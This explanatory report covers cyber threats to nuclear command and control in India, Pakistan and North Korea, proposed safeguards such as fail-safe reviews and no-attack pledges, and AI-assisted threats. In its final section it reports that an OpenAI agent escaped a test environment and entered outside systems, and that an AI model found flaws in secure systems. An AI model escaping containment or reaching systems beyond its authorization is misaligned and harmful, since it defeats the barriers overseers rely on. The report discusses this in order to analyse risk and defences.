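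Several of the conditions that worry Wan were present. The aircraft had both nuclear and conventional roles, the attacker had nuclear-armed supporters, and Russia had recently broadened its doctrine. Ukraine reportedly didn't tell the United States in advance, but Russia couldn't be sure of that. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but Russian officials did not.

Russia's lack of a nuclear response is weak evidence of how it would react to a cyberattack, because Russia could inspect the wrecked aircraft and see roughly what it had lost. After a cyberattack on the same bombers' communications, Russia might have been much less certain about the damage, who had caused it and whether more attacks were coming.

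## India, Pakistan and North Korea

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought each other in May 2025. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda judge to have nuclear missions, and both countries used cyber operations. How close the strikes and cyber operations came to affecting nuclear decisions depends on how the two countries control their nuclear weapons.

The Nautilus Institute, a research group in California, published the two fullest public accounts in 2019, as papers for the workshop that Hayes and colleagues summarized. The papers describe who gives orders and who keeps the warheads, but contain very little about computers.

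### India

*Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* (Ramana and Borja, 2019) reports that only the prime minister can authorize nuclear use. The prime minister chairs the Political Council, one of the two layers of India's Nuclear Command Authority. The national security adviser chairs the other, the Executive Council, which passes the decision to the Strategic Forces Command. The government says it has alternative chains of command in case an attack destroys the normal one, but it hasn't said who belongs to them.

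For many years India reportedly divided each weapon among three organizations, so none of them could launch one alone. The Department of Atomic Energy kept the fissile core, the defence research organization kept the rest of the warhead, and the armed forces kept the missiles and aircraft. A hacker would have had to deceive all three with a forged order, and any of them might have asked for confirmation while the parts were in transit.

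This protection is valuable because it doesn't depend on software. But, like code locks, it wouldn't stop a genuine order from a prime minister who believed a false report. It could also make a cut communications link more serious, because three organizations would have to coordinate before India could retaliate.

India's warning system includes two Israeli-made Green Pine radars, and the military has been acquiring satellites that could also give warning. Most information about its nuclear communications comes from officials and the press. Shyam Saran, a former chairman of the National Security Advisory Board, said in 2013 that the network was secure, had back-ups and could withstand radiation and electronic interference. A magazine reported in 1998 that a launch order would consist of agreed codes sent over several separate channels. That would make an order much harder to forge if the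 channels didn't share equipment. But Saran was defending the credibility of India's deterrent, and the magazine was describing plans made within two months of India's nuclear tests.

An older Indian arrangement was almost immune to hacking because its instructions were in a book, which nobody could alter remotely. V. S. Arunachalam, a former scientific adviser to the government, said that if New Delhi were destroyed, a certain commander would go to a safe, open the book and follow its instructions step by step. But like a British submarine commander with the prime minister's letter, this officer would first have to confirm that the capital had been destroyed, and might depend on electronic communications to do so.

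In a journal article, Borja and Ramana use India's military command centres, satellites and communications to infer what its nuclear system may be like. This method is sensible because the military and nuclear systems probably use similar technology, but it could miss special safeguards on the nuclear side. Borja and Ramana stress how little information is public, and they don't assess cyber risk.

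South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security, lists ways to attack Indian or Pakistani early-warning systems, such as spoofing a missile launch or disrupting satellite ground stations. Almost any modern warning system could face the same attacks, so the list is a good reason for India to test its system but not evidence that the system is especially weak.

### Canisters and submarines

India may be giving up some of the protection that comes from storing warheads separately. It has tested Agni missiles from sealed canisters, which protect missiles in transit and can serve as launch tubes. The strategist Bharat Karnad, whom Ramana and Borja quote, calls canister-stored missiles "ready-to-fire weapons" that would allow India to launch on warning or strike first. But they would be ready to fire only with their warheads attached, and outsiders can't see inside a canister to check.

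A submarine on patrol can't collect warheads from a depot, so it must already carry them if it is to retaliate. Codes and procedures must then prevent unauthorised use, as storing the warheads separately did before, and the crew need a reliable way to receive orders under water. General K. Sundarji, an advocate of Indian nuclear weapons who later became army chief, wrote in 1984 that missile submarines "pose serious problems" for command and communications, and that land-based missiles were easier to connect.

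Kristensen and Korda estimate that India may have started putting a small number of warheads on one submarine that makes occasional patrols. SIPRI's yearbook summary (2026) lists 12 of India's 190 warheads as deployed. SIPRI's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) uses the words "may now occasionally deploy" for both India and China.

The headline of The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* omits the word "may", which the article quotes and italicizes. The figure of 12 is an inference from India's patrols and its use of canisters, and nobody outside the government has counted the warheads on board.

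### Pakistan

Pakistan's prime minister heads its National Command Authority, but the armed forces have the real control, according to *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019) by Feroz Hassan Khan, a former Pakistani brigadier who teaches at an American naval college. The authority's secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, has more than 100 officers under a three-star general. It plans nuclear operations, guards the warheads and controls the movement of all nuclear forces.

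When Khan wrote, the division answered to the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff committee. A constitutional amendment abolished that post in November 2025 and made the army chief head of all the armed forces as well.

In peacetime, Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft. Khan thinks the warheads probably have built-in codes, which the Strategic Plans Division would release only after the National Command Authority had approved their use. An intruder who forged an order without the right codes would therefore achieve little.

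The division decided that nuclear forces needed their own communications system, separate from the one for conventional forces. But the two systems meet at the National Command Centre, where staff combine information from satellites, drones and all three services into a single picture that leaders would use for both conventional and nuclear decisions. In 2012 the military announced a "fully automated" support system that could follow a missile's flight in real time. It described the system as a way to keep decision makers informed, which doesn't imply that a computer can order a launch.

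An attack on Pakistan's ordinary military network might leave its nuclear links intact. False data in the shared picture would be more dangerous because several sources pass through one centre, as they did at NORAD.

Pakistan's military has described its command system as digital and networked, which is fairly good evidence that the system is exposed to cyber threats. Evidence about how easily anyone could get in is poor. Khan writes that Pakistan is "grappling" with cyber threats to the system, but he doesn't identify a flaw, an intrusion or a test result.

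### False messages and cut links in a crisis

India and Pakistan would have little time to react to a missile launch, and a simple formula gives a rough estimate. On a flat Earth with no air, a missile launched at 45 degrees would travel a distance R in about √(2R/g) seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Islamabad and Delhi are roughly 700 kilometres apart, so a missile fired from one to the other would take about 380 seconds, or just over six minutes. Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile would take about two minutes to cover its maximum range of 60 to 70 kilometres. Real flights would last somewhat longer because the formula ignores the time the missile spends accelerating.

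Even if a warning reached leaders in Delhi or Islamabad within three to four minutes, as the Pentagon reportedly expects in China, they would have only two or three minutes left.

A false alarm about missiles in flight may be less dangerous in India and Pakistan than in the United States, because leaders would have hardly any time to act on it. Khan thinks neither country can get warning good enough for launch on warning. He expects both to rely on "launch on orders", in which weapons are launched only when surviving leaders give the command.

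Leaders then face the pressure hours or days earlier, when they must decide whether to take weapons out of storage, assemble them and disperse them. A forged report that the other side was already doing this would have time to influence that decision. Khan also notes that both arsenals are moving towards higher readiness and launch on warning, which would make a false alarm about missiles in flight more dangerous again.

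Dispersing nuclear weapons creates what the political scientist Scott Sagan calls the "vulnerability-invulnerability paradox". Dispersed weapons are more likely to survive an attack than stored ones, which an enemy can find and bomb, but they are more exposed to accidents and theft. Pakistan's Nasr missiles would have to leave storage early and move close to the fighting to be of any use. Each dispersed unit also needs a working link to central command when the enemy is most likely to be attacking communications.

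A state that fears losing those links may authorize others in advance to launch. Pakistan's 2007 ordinance on nuclear command allowed the head of the authority to delegate "all or any" of its powers to the director of the Strategic Plans Division or someone else. The ordinance made delegation legal, but it doesn't show that any officer has ever received permission to launch. Officials have promised central control in all circumstances, but according to Khan they have also mentioned plans for organized delegation.

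| How a state holds its weapons | Effect of a false report or order | Effect of a cut link |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads stored separately | Several groups must act before a launch, so someone may notice the mistake | Retaliation is slower or fails |
| Assembled weapons, central control | Leaders who believe a false report can order a launch quickly | Locked weapons stay locked, and leaders may fear losing them |
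| Assembled weapons, delegated authority | A local commander might act on it alone | A commander might take silence to mean that the leaders are dead |

Delegation becomes more dangerous as more people receive launch authority. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten commanders could each launch if they believed their leaders were dead, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly concluding this from a loss of contact. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would make the mistake would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If all ten received the same false report, they might all make the same mistake.

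### The conflict of May 2025

The fighting began after a terrorist attack near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, in April. India struck what it said were terrorist bases in Pakistan, and the conflict grew until each country was firing missiles at the other's territory. The Pakistani think tank CISS (2026) says this had never happened before.

SIPRI also describes the conflict as the first in which India and Pakistan "overtly" made cyber operations part of the fighting, which does not rule out earlier secret operations. Pytlak's *India Pakistan Cyber Skirmishes and the Challenge of Attribution* likewise describes a significant change in how the two countries fight, and stresses how hard it is to establish who carried out an attack. Neither SIPRI's yearbook summary nor Wan's paper on escalation reports a breach of a nuclear warning system, a weapons store or a link that carries nuclear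 orders.

There is more evidence of disinformation. Wan describes how mainstream media in both countries broadcast AI-generated material that supported false stories of captured territory and successful attacks on strategic targets. Wan also cites a Times of India report in which India's chief of defence staff said countering fake news had taken up 15% of the armed forces' time.

False reports of military losses could matter more in Pakistan than in most countries. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, then head of the Strategic Plans Division, told two Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if it lost too much territory or too many of its forces, or if it faced economic strangulation or severe domestic instability. He deliberately kept these thresholds vague. A leader who believed the false reports might think Pakistan was close to the first two.

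Unlike the public, however, a general can contact a base to check whether it has been destroyed. Fake videos are therefore more likely to affect leaders indirectly, by angering or frightening the public. Lindsay warned in 2019 that even social media propaganda might be destabilizing in a nuclear crisis if it confused political and intelligence assessments.

The clearest public sign of nuclear decision making came on 10 May, after India attacked several Pakistani air bases. Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister then said no meeting was planned. The announcement may have been a signal to India and the United States. The air strikes were the obvious reason for it, and there is no public evidence that hacking or a fake video played any part.

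Wan nevertheless writes that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", and that a direct nuclear confrontation was possible. The claim rests on a single paragraph, which gives no example of a leader who believed a fake or changed a decision because of one. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* keeps the conditional wording in its opening sentence, but its headline makes the danger sound more definite. Wan also warns that similar efforts might work "more successfully" in a future crisis, which suggests that those of 2025 did little to confuse the two governments.

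The Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar takes a calmer view, arguing in *Stability under Pressure* (2026) that deterrence prevented a general war and kept nuclear weapons in the background, although it didn't stop India from using conventional force. Kristensen and Korda also find that both sides deliberately kept the conflict conventional, but they still regard rapid, unexpected escalation as a serious risk.

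CISS is more worried about India keeping nuclear weapons deployed, which it argues would leave both sides less time to decide and give Pakistan a reason to raise its alert level earlier in a crisis. The argument is reasonable, even though a Pakistani institute might be expected to blame India, and it applies equally to Pakistani weapons moved close to the border.

*AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, an Asia-Pacific Leadership Network commentary, warns that an attack on a system near the nuclear network, or shared with it, might make leaders distrust their warning data and act quickly for fear of being paralysed. The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan provides no evidence either way, because there is no public sign that either government had such doubts.

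### North Korea

Under a law of September 2022, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, holds all decisive powers over nuclear weapons, and a command body whose members he appoints assists him. Outsiders know very little about how he would send an order, how the forces would check that it was real, or who has custody of the warheads. North Korea isn't known to have missile-warning satellites, so it might learn of an attack late.

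Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has assembled around 60 warheads, and SIPRI lists few or none of them as deployed. If the warheads are in storage, North Korea has some of the same protection against a forged order as India and Pakistan. But some of its missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, which creates a risk of entanglement. Its new long-range missile, the Hwasong-20, uses solid fuel. Crews can generally prepare solid-fuel missiles faster than liquid-fuelled ones, which leaves less time to discover a mistake.

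The main evidence of cyber exposure comes from the debris of North Korea's three-stage Unha-3 rocket, launched in December 2012. Unal and Lewis report that most of the recovered components were not under United Nations sanctions and came from Britain, the United States and South Korea. A United Nations panel also found foreign parts, including pressure transmitters and a filter against electromagnetic interference, in the Unha-3 and in a separate test in February 2016. Unal and Lewis conclude that the missile programme is clearly vulnerable to cyber infiltration, at least through its supply chain.

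The debris is strong evidence that North Korea depended on foreign parts. To exploit that dependence, an attacker would have to know which parts the country was buying, tamper with the right ones before delivery and get them past any inspection. Off-the-shelf parts make this harder in one respect, because the attacker must pick out the few going to North Korea.

The risk also depends on the type of part. A pressure transmitter that gave false readings might cause a launch to fail. A simple electrical filter contains no software, so an attacker could make it faulty but couldn't use it to run malicious code. Unal and Lewis don't report that anyone had tampered with the recovered parts. The reported American sabotage of North Korean missile tests makes such tampering more believable, but it doesn't show that anyone used these parts to carry out the sabotage.

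Unal and Lewis also overstate the finding. They first describe a vulnerability in the "missile programme", but in the next paragraph they call it a vulnerability in the "nuclear weapons programme". A bad component might stop a missile from flying properly. It couldn't be used to forge an order from Kim, or to show him a false attack unless it was part of a warning or communications system. The Unha-3 was a satellite launcher, and North Korea has built several new missiles since 2012. The evidence supports moderate suspicion about missile parts from that period, but almost no conclusion about the command system today.

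North Korea's efforts to protect that system may pose the greater danger. Because Kim holds all the authority, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing him or cutting him off from his forces. Delegating launch authority or automating launch would counter this, as Russia's Perimeter system is meant to, but would also make it easier for a mistake to start a nuclear war.

Under North Korea's 2022 law, if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. "Automatically" could refer to a machine, but it could equally mean that officers have standing orders and need no further permission. The law might also be a bluff, but testing that would risk a nuclear strike.

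A threat deters only if others know about it, which is a good reason to publish such a rule. Lindsay illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union keeps its doomsday machine secret, and adds that hackers who broke into such a machine might disable it or accidentally set it off.

North Korea's nuclear law doesn't specify whether a cyberattack counts as an attack on the command system, or how officers would tell one from an ordinary breakdown. If Kim Jong Un lost contact with his forces during a crisis, his officers might not know whether he was dead, hackers had cut the line or the equipment had failed. An enemy that blocked his communications to prevent a launch could instead prompt his officers to launch.

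## What the studies recommend and what governments have done

Some of the studies' proposals would help keep intruders out. Others would provide more time and better information, which are the main needs of an officer who has lost contact with Kim Jong Un or an American president with ten minutes to judge a warning. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that technical protection can never remove the cyber threat entirely, so governments must also change their nuclear policies. Governments have mostly confined themselves to technical protection, which each can improve alone and in secret.

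### More time to decide

With more time to decide, leaders could wait until a false warning was shown to be false. In 2018 Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer counted nearly 1,000 nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes. They concluded that more decision time, perhaps through changes in alert status, "may be the only way to compensate" for cyber risks to early warning.

A government can gain time by changing its plans or its equipment. It could drop launch on warning from its plans, but a frightened leader might quickly reverse that. A physical change, such as removing a part the missile needs to fly, would delay a launch even if leaders believed the warning. Storing warheads separately, as India and Pakistan have done, has much the same effect.

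Critics worry most about missiles in silos, which an enemy could destroy before crews could make them ready to launch. In a crisis, both sides might also hurry to put their missiles back on alert, and each might take the other's preparations for the start of an attack. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer partly meet these objections by asking only for options that would leave a country able to retaliate, and by recommending that the United States work out mutual steps with other countries. A country with submarines at sea can wait, because losing its silos wouldn't disarm it, but the case for taking missiles off alert is weaker for a country whose forces are mostly on land.

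No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have lowered its alert level because of cyber threats. China seems to be moving towards launch on warning, and Khan saw a similar trend in India and Pakistan.

NTI's study group also debated an option called "decide under attack". The president, on hearing of an incoming attack, would order a nuclear response that took effect only after a set period, such as ten hours. The order might also depend on a second condition, such as confirmation of a nuclear attack and of who was responsible.

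Supporters argued that the president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, while a real attack would still bring retaliation, which would strengthen deterrence. Opponents feared that a president might give such an order too readily because it wasn't final. Reversing it might be technically difficult, and news of it could leak and prompt another country to attack. If the president were incapacitated within the ten hours, the response might go ahead without a human making the final decision. That would raise legal problems and rule out a response in proportion to the damage.

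Ten hours is much longer than a missile's flight, so the option would mean giving up the chance to launch silo-based missiles before they were hit, just as simply waiting would. It would add an assurance that retaliation would follow even if the president didn't survive, which is also the purpose of Russia's Perimeter system.

But the delay would give hackers a new target. Without a second condition, an attacker who faked a warning and then blocked the cancellation for ten hours could cause a nuclear launch. Requiring confirmed nuclear explosions would remove most of that danger, although proving who was responsible could take longer than ten hours. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer didn't endorse the option but asked for more study, and no government is known to have adopted it.

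### A promise to stay out

A no-attack pledge is meant to keep states from interfering with each other's NC3. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggested one in 2018, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative made a similar proposal after its dialogue with Russian experts. The Chinese participants in Carnegie's study generally favoured a pledge too.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also see a benefit after an intrusion. If states had promised to leave NC3 alone, a victim could more readily assume that a non-state group was responsible, and might not retaliate against a rival. But a state that broke its promise could use the same assumption to avoid blame.

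Nobody has a good way to check whether a state is keeping such a pledge. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government can easily hide malicious software. Governments are also unlikely to let a rival search their command networks for signs of intrusion, because the search would reveal how the networks work. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call a pledge covering highly integrated systems "essentially impossible to verify".

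Espionage makes it difficult to word a pledge against cyberattacks on nuclear command and control. A pledge that banned only disruption would let states go on spying, and the target still couldn't tell whether an intruder meant to spy or to sabotage. A ban on all intrusion would be clearer, but governments would have to give up intelligence they value.

Systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces further complicate the pledge. If it covered every satellite and radar with some nuclear role, it would also protect much of what an enemy uses to fight a conventional war. Limiting it to dedicated nuclear systems would leave out the shared ones, where misunderstandings are most likely.

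An unverifiable promise may still change behaviour. It would give officials a reason to demand a leader's approval before any intrusion, and a state caught breaking it would face political consequences. States could also make the promise without a treaty. According to NTI's 2023 report, as quoted by the news site Common Dreams, such commitments could take "various political or legal formats". But the day before that report appeared, the Pentagon published a summary of a cyber strategy that included disrupting adversaries' activities below the level of armed conflict. The Pentagon also promised in the strategy to manage the risk of unintended escalation, which might leave room to exempt NC3.

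According to Wan, who cites a New York Times article of 15 June 2021, the United States and Russia had "initial discussions" on declaring NC3 off limits to cyber operations. The article appeared the day before Presidents Biden and Putin met in Geneva, so it could not report the outcome of the discussions. Russia invaded Ukraine eight months later, and neither government has announced such a pledge.

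### Separating nuclear from conventional systems

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that, as an alternative to a pledge, countries could agree to use separate systems for their nuclear and conventional forces. They would also warn each other that an attack on a nuclear system would have serious consequences. An enemy in a conventional war could then attack ordinary military communications without seeming to threaten the nuclear deterrent. NTI's 2023 report, as quoted by Common Dreams, describes modernization as an opportunity, since states are replacing much of the equipment anyway.

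Separating nuclear and conventional systems would be expensive. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon's plans for 2026 included $1.3 billion for one programme of hardened communications satellites and $12.9 billion for missile warning and tracking from space. That money is for modernization, but a second set of satellites for conventional use would presumably also cost billions. Engineers would then have to keep checking that nobody had accidentally reconnected the two networks, for example through shared maintenance equipment.

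Separating nuclear from conventional command systems might also reveal which systems are nuclear. That would help an enemy avoid them if it wanted to prevent nuclear war, but it would also help an enemy planning a nuclear first strike to target them. Conventional forces would also lose the protection they get from sharing systems with nuclear forces. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think this protection may be why some countries share them.

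An attack on a system used only for nuclear forces would be hard to explain as part of a conventional war, so a threat to retaliate for it would be more believable. This should help deter a deliberate attack. But an accidental attack could be more dangerous, because the victim would have fewer innocent explanations to consider.

According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials, by contrast, have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems, and the Pentagon has sought to use commercial systems in future NC3.

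### Technical resilience

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend using varied components, so that one flaw can't disable several systems at once, and keeping some non-digital equipment. They also want simpler designs, more diagnostic testing, a wider range of suppliers, and security requirements for new ones.

The benefit of varied equipment depends on what the attacker wants to do. Suppose that three routes carry launch orders, and that an attacker has an independent 10% chance (an invented figure) of finding a usable flaw in each product. A flaw lets the attacker block or forge orders on any route that uses that product. The example ignores the codes that authenticate real orders.

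| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker can block a real order | Chance that the attacker can forge an order |
|---|---|---|
| Three routes using the same product | 10% | 10% |
| Three different products; the crew acts on any one route | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three different products; the crew needs two routes to agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Using different products almost removes the danger of a blocked order, but it gives a forger three products to try. Requiring two routes to agree makes forgery much harder but somewhat reduces reliability. A government that buys varied equipment therefore needs rules for what crews should do when the routes disagree.

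Analogue back-ups avoid software flaws, but they usually carry less information, and operators who seldom use them may lose the skill. They are probably best suited to short messages and to checking what a digital system shows.

Some intrusions will succeed anyway. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer want the government to maintain a group of experts who understand both hacking and nuclear systems, including people it can recall at short notice. Such a team could be very useful if someone found malicious code during a days-long crisis, but it could do little in the few minutes after a missile warning.

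Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer warn that better protection could cause instability if it made the United States much more confident in its systems than other states were in theirs. They recommend talks with those states to reduce this danger. The concern seems a weak reason to leave known flaws unrepaired, particularly since a false warning in the United States would endanger its rivals too.

Congress has written several of these ideas into law. The 2017 act that ordered yearly assessments of NC3's cyber resilience also called for a plan for a Strategic Cybersecurity Program covering nuclear forces and other important systems. Breaking Defense reported that a later defence bill required a schedule for carrying out the first assessment's recommendations, which suggests that the assessors had found problems. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for 2024 required a "threat-driven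 cyber defense construct" for NC3.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also found that the Navy and Air Force were each spending about $500 million on improvements to strategic command and control, with cybersecurity among the stated priorities. The spending and the laws are good evidence of effort, but only the secret test results could show whether the systems have become harder to attack.

### Hotlines and shared information

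A state that finds an intrusion or sees a strange warning may want to ask the other side about it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange messages about arms control and related matters. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that staff at the American centre maintain the line 24 hours a day and translate incoming messages immediately. The centre also exchanges messages with more than 50 other partners and serves 13 agreements, including some on cyber matters. The line to Russia was still working in October 2023, more than a year and a half into the war in Ukraine.

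A hotline may not help if an attacker cuts the line, a guilty government lies, or a victim does not want to reveal that it has found the intruder. Staff also need time to translate messages and pass them on, so a hotline is better suited to an intrusion, which leaves hours or days for discussion, than to a missile that may land in 15 minutes. Even so, a prompt denial could give a cautious leader a reason to wait.

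Wan recommends updating older military agreements to cover cyber and space operations. Norway and Russia made a similar update in 2021, extending their agreement on incidents at sea to include remotely operated deep-sea vehicles. States have also tried to set up regional points of contact for cyber incidents. But Wan describes the tools that Russia and the West inherited from the Cold War as "frayed", because arrangements for exchanging military information have collapsed or deteriorated.

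Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer go further and propose that armed forces cooperate to improve early warning. One country could then check a suspicious warning against another's data. The joint centre planned for Moscow was supposed to allow this but never opened.

### Fail-safe reviews

A country can conduct a fail-safe review without an agreement with a rival, which avoids many of the difficulties of a pledge or a shared warning centre. The United States carried out the first from 1990 to 1992, at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, to lead it. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report* (2026), the committee protected its independence by hearing from experts outside government, using "red teams" to challenge the system, and taking account of dissent.

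*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits Kirkpatrick's committee with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorized, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. Outsiders can confirm very few of them because much of the committee's report is still classified. The best documented step is adding coded control devices to American missile submarines, which NTI thinks the Pentagon completed in 1996 or 1997.

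The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, but little is public about what it recommended or what the Pentagon did. A skilled hacker could also use such a device to stop genuine retaliation.

Nunn, by then co-chair of NTI, and Ernest Moniz began pressing for a new review in early 2020, according to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*. They wanted an independent body with scientists and private-sector experts, and recommendations on policy as well as equipment. In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered a review similar to Kirkpatrick's that would address cyber risks. NTI reports that the reviewers finished in 2024 after examining all American nuclear systems, and Congress received a briefing.

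The public has seen none of the findings. The Biden administration reasoned that releasing even part of them might create an expectation that other countries would publish their own, which could discourage them from holding reviews. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) reports this explanation but calls the secrecy "a missed opportunity" to promote reviews elsewhere.

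The administration's reasoning is plausible, since a government is more likely to look for faults if it doesn't have to publish them. But keeping the findings secret leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the American review achieved anything. In October 2025 NTI and its partners planned to keep encouraging the American government to implement the findings, which suggests the work was unfinished. The Pentagon had also needed several years to carry out the 1992 recommendations.

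NTI and its partners have held workshops with experts and officials from five other nuclear-armed states. At a meeting in London in October 2024, British officials opposed an American-style review. According to NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), they said that an in-house body already continuously reviews Britain's only nuclear weapon system, and that the United States checks the arrangements every year under a 1958 agreement.

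The argument against duplicating work is reasonable, but NTI describes the in-house process as only "semi-independent". The United States also supplies Britain's Trident missiles, so the American reviewers may be partly checking their own country's work. British ministers can't discuss the review arrangements even with Parliament, so outsiders can't verify them.

French officials also saw no immediate need for an independent review. France relies on a set of rules called the *Contrôle gouvernemental*, and the gendarmerie unit that carries out some of the checks is outside the chief of staff's control. NTI's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) reports that a presidential decree updated the rules in February 2024 because critical computer systems were becoming more vulnerable. A decree in April 2025 tightened control over subcontracting.

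These changes are better evidence than a general assurance because they show the French government responding to cyber and supply-chain risks. An internal system can still miss a mistake that everyone inside it makes, so one of NTI's principles is that reviewers should have no current operational duties in the nuclear forces. Another is that people who disclose weaknesses to reviewers should not be punished.

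In China, India and Pakistan the idea is still under discussion. Former American officials talked about it with Indian experts in New Delhi in February 2025, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) describes plans to keep promoting a Chinese review after meetings in 2024 and 2025.

Pakistani officials joined a second American–Pakistani dialogue in May 2026. Participants said that Pakistan already examines some of these risks internally, but only a few people can see risks across the whole system day to day. That is a strong argument for a review, because dangerous faults could arise between organizations that each guard their own part well.

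No other nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have completed an independent review like the American ones. A government could have done so secretly, since NTI doesn't ask governments to publish their reviews. In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* still called for reviews in every country with nuclear weapons, now covering AI as well.

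### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, meet every few years to review it. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed document, as did the previous two. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the result "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

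Agreement at the NPT review conference would probably have done little to protect NC3. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* reports that the fourth revised draft still mentioned strategic risk reduction but had weaker language on disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* blames the five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognizes, which insisted on removing any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. The United States said it had proposed talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but the five disagreed about how to reduce nuclear risks. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, so even a strong text would not have bound them.

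NTI and its Chinese partners had hoped the five recognized nuclear states would issue a joint statement on fail-safe reviews before the conference, though they were willing to wait longer for a meaningful one. The five have apparently issued no such statement. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) finds that divisions remained in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear technology.

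| Measure | Main proposers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More decision time through changes in alert status | Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer | No known reduction in alert because of cyber threats; China appears to be moving towards launch on warning |
| "Decide under attack" | Some members of NTI's 2018 study group | No known adoption |
| No-attack pledge | Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer; NTI's US–Russian dialogue; Chinese experts in Carnegie's study | Initial US–Russian discussions in 2021; no announced agreement |
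| Separate nuclear and conventional systems | Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer; NTI's US–Russian dialogue | No known agreement; American officials have discussed integration |
| Technical resilience | Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer; Defense Science Board | American law requires yearly assessments and a cyber defence plan; results are secret |
| Hotlines and shared information | Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer; Wan | US–Russian line working as of October 2023; joint warning centre never opened |
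| Fail-safe reviews | NTI and its partners | American review finished in 2024, with findings secret; Britain and France prefer their own systems; no other comparable review known |

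## Threats assisted by artificial intelligence

Most of the studies behind these proposals predate AI systems that can find serious flaws in well-protected software. In 2018 Unal and Lewis, who consulted AI specialists, included robotic and autonomous systems among their 13 areas and worried that people might accept a machine's output without question. In the SIPRI paper *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Chernavskikh described growing interest among states in using AI for early warning, intelligence and nuclear command, but thought that unreliability and other practical problems might slow its adoption.

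AI could contribute to a nuclear crisis in three ways. Attackers could use it to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. They could also deceive or corrupt the AI that a state uses for warning, intelligence or planning. Finally, AI-generated false information could mislead leaders and their advisers. Each threat calls for a different defence, since repairing a flaw in a communications network would not stop a fake video from misleading leaders.

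### Finding and exploiting weaknesses

*We have started losing control of AI* (Lovely, 2026), an opinion article, says that Anthropic's Mythos model quickly found serious holes in some of the world's most secure systems, including software belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). It cites a Reuters report for the claim about the NSA.

Such abilities may not stay with one company for long. Lovely writes that OpenAI quickly followed Anthropic. If similar models become free to download, their developers won't be able to withdraw downloaded copies or see how people use them. But running many copies of a strong model takes a lot of computing power, which favours states over small groups.

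An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and got into outside computer systems. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin sees the incident as a reason not to rely on assurances about how a model will behave, and to put several barriers between AI tools and anything they aren't authorized to reach. He also writes that it doesn't show that a language model could penetrate nuclear command systems.

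Neither case is known to have involved NC3. An attacker would still have to complete every step in the table below to affect NC3. The figures are invented and based on the assumption that AI helps mainly with the early steps.

| Step | Without AI | AI helps with the early steps | AI makes the early steps certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a connected system | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Cross to the system that matters | 10% | 50% | 100% |
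| Change something important | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Avoid notice | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All four | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

AI raises an attacker's chance of success 25-fold. But even an attacker who could always get in would succeed only once in 1,000 attempts, because changing something important requires secret knowledge of the system. However, contractors may hold some of that knowledge on ordinary company networks, which AI makes easier to enter, and an attacker who stole the designs could use AI to study them.

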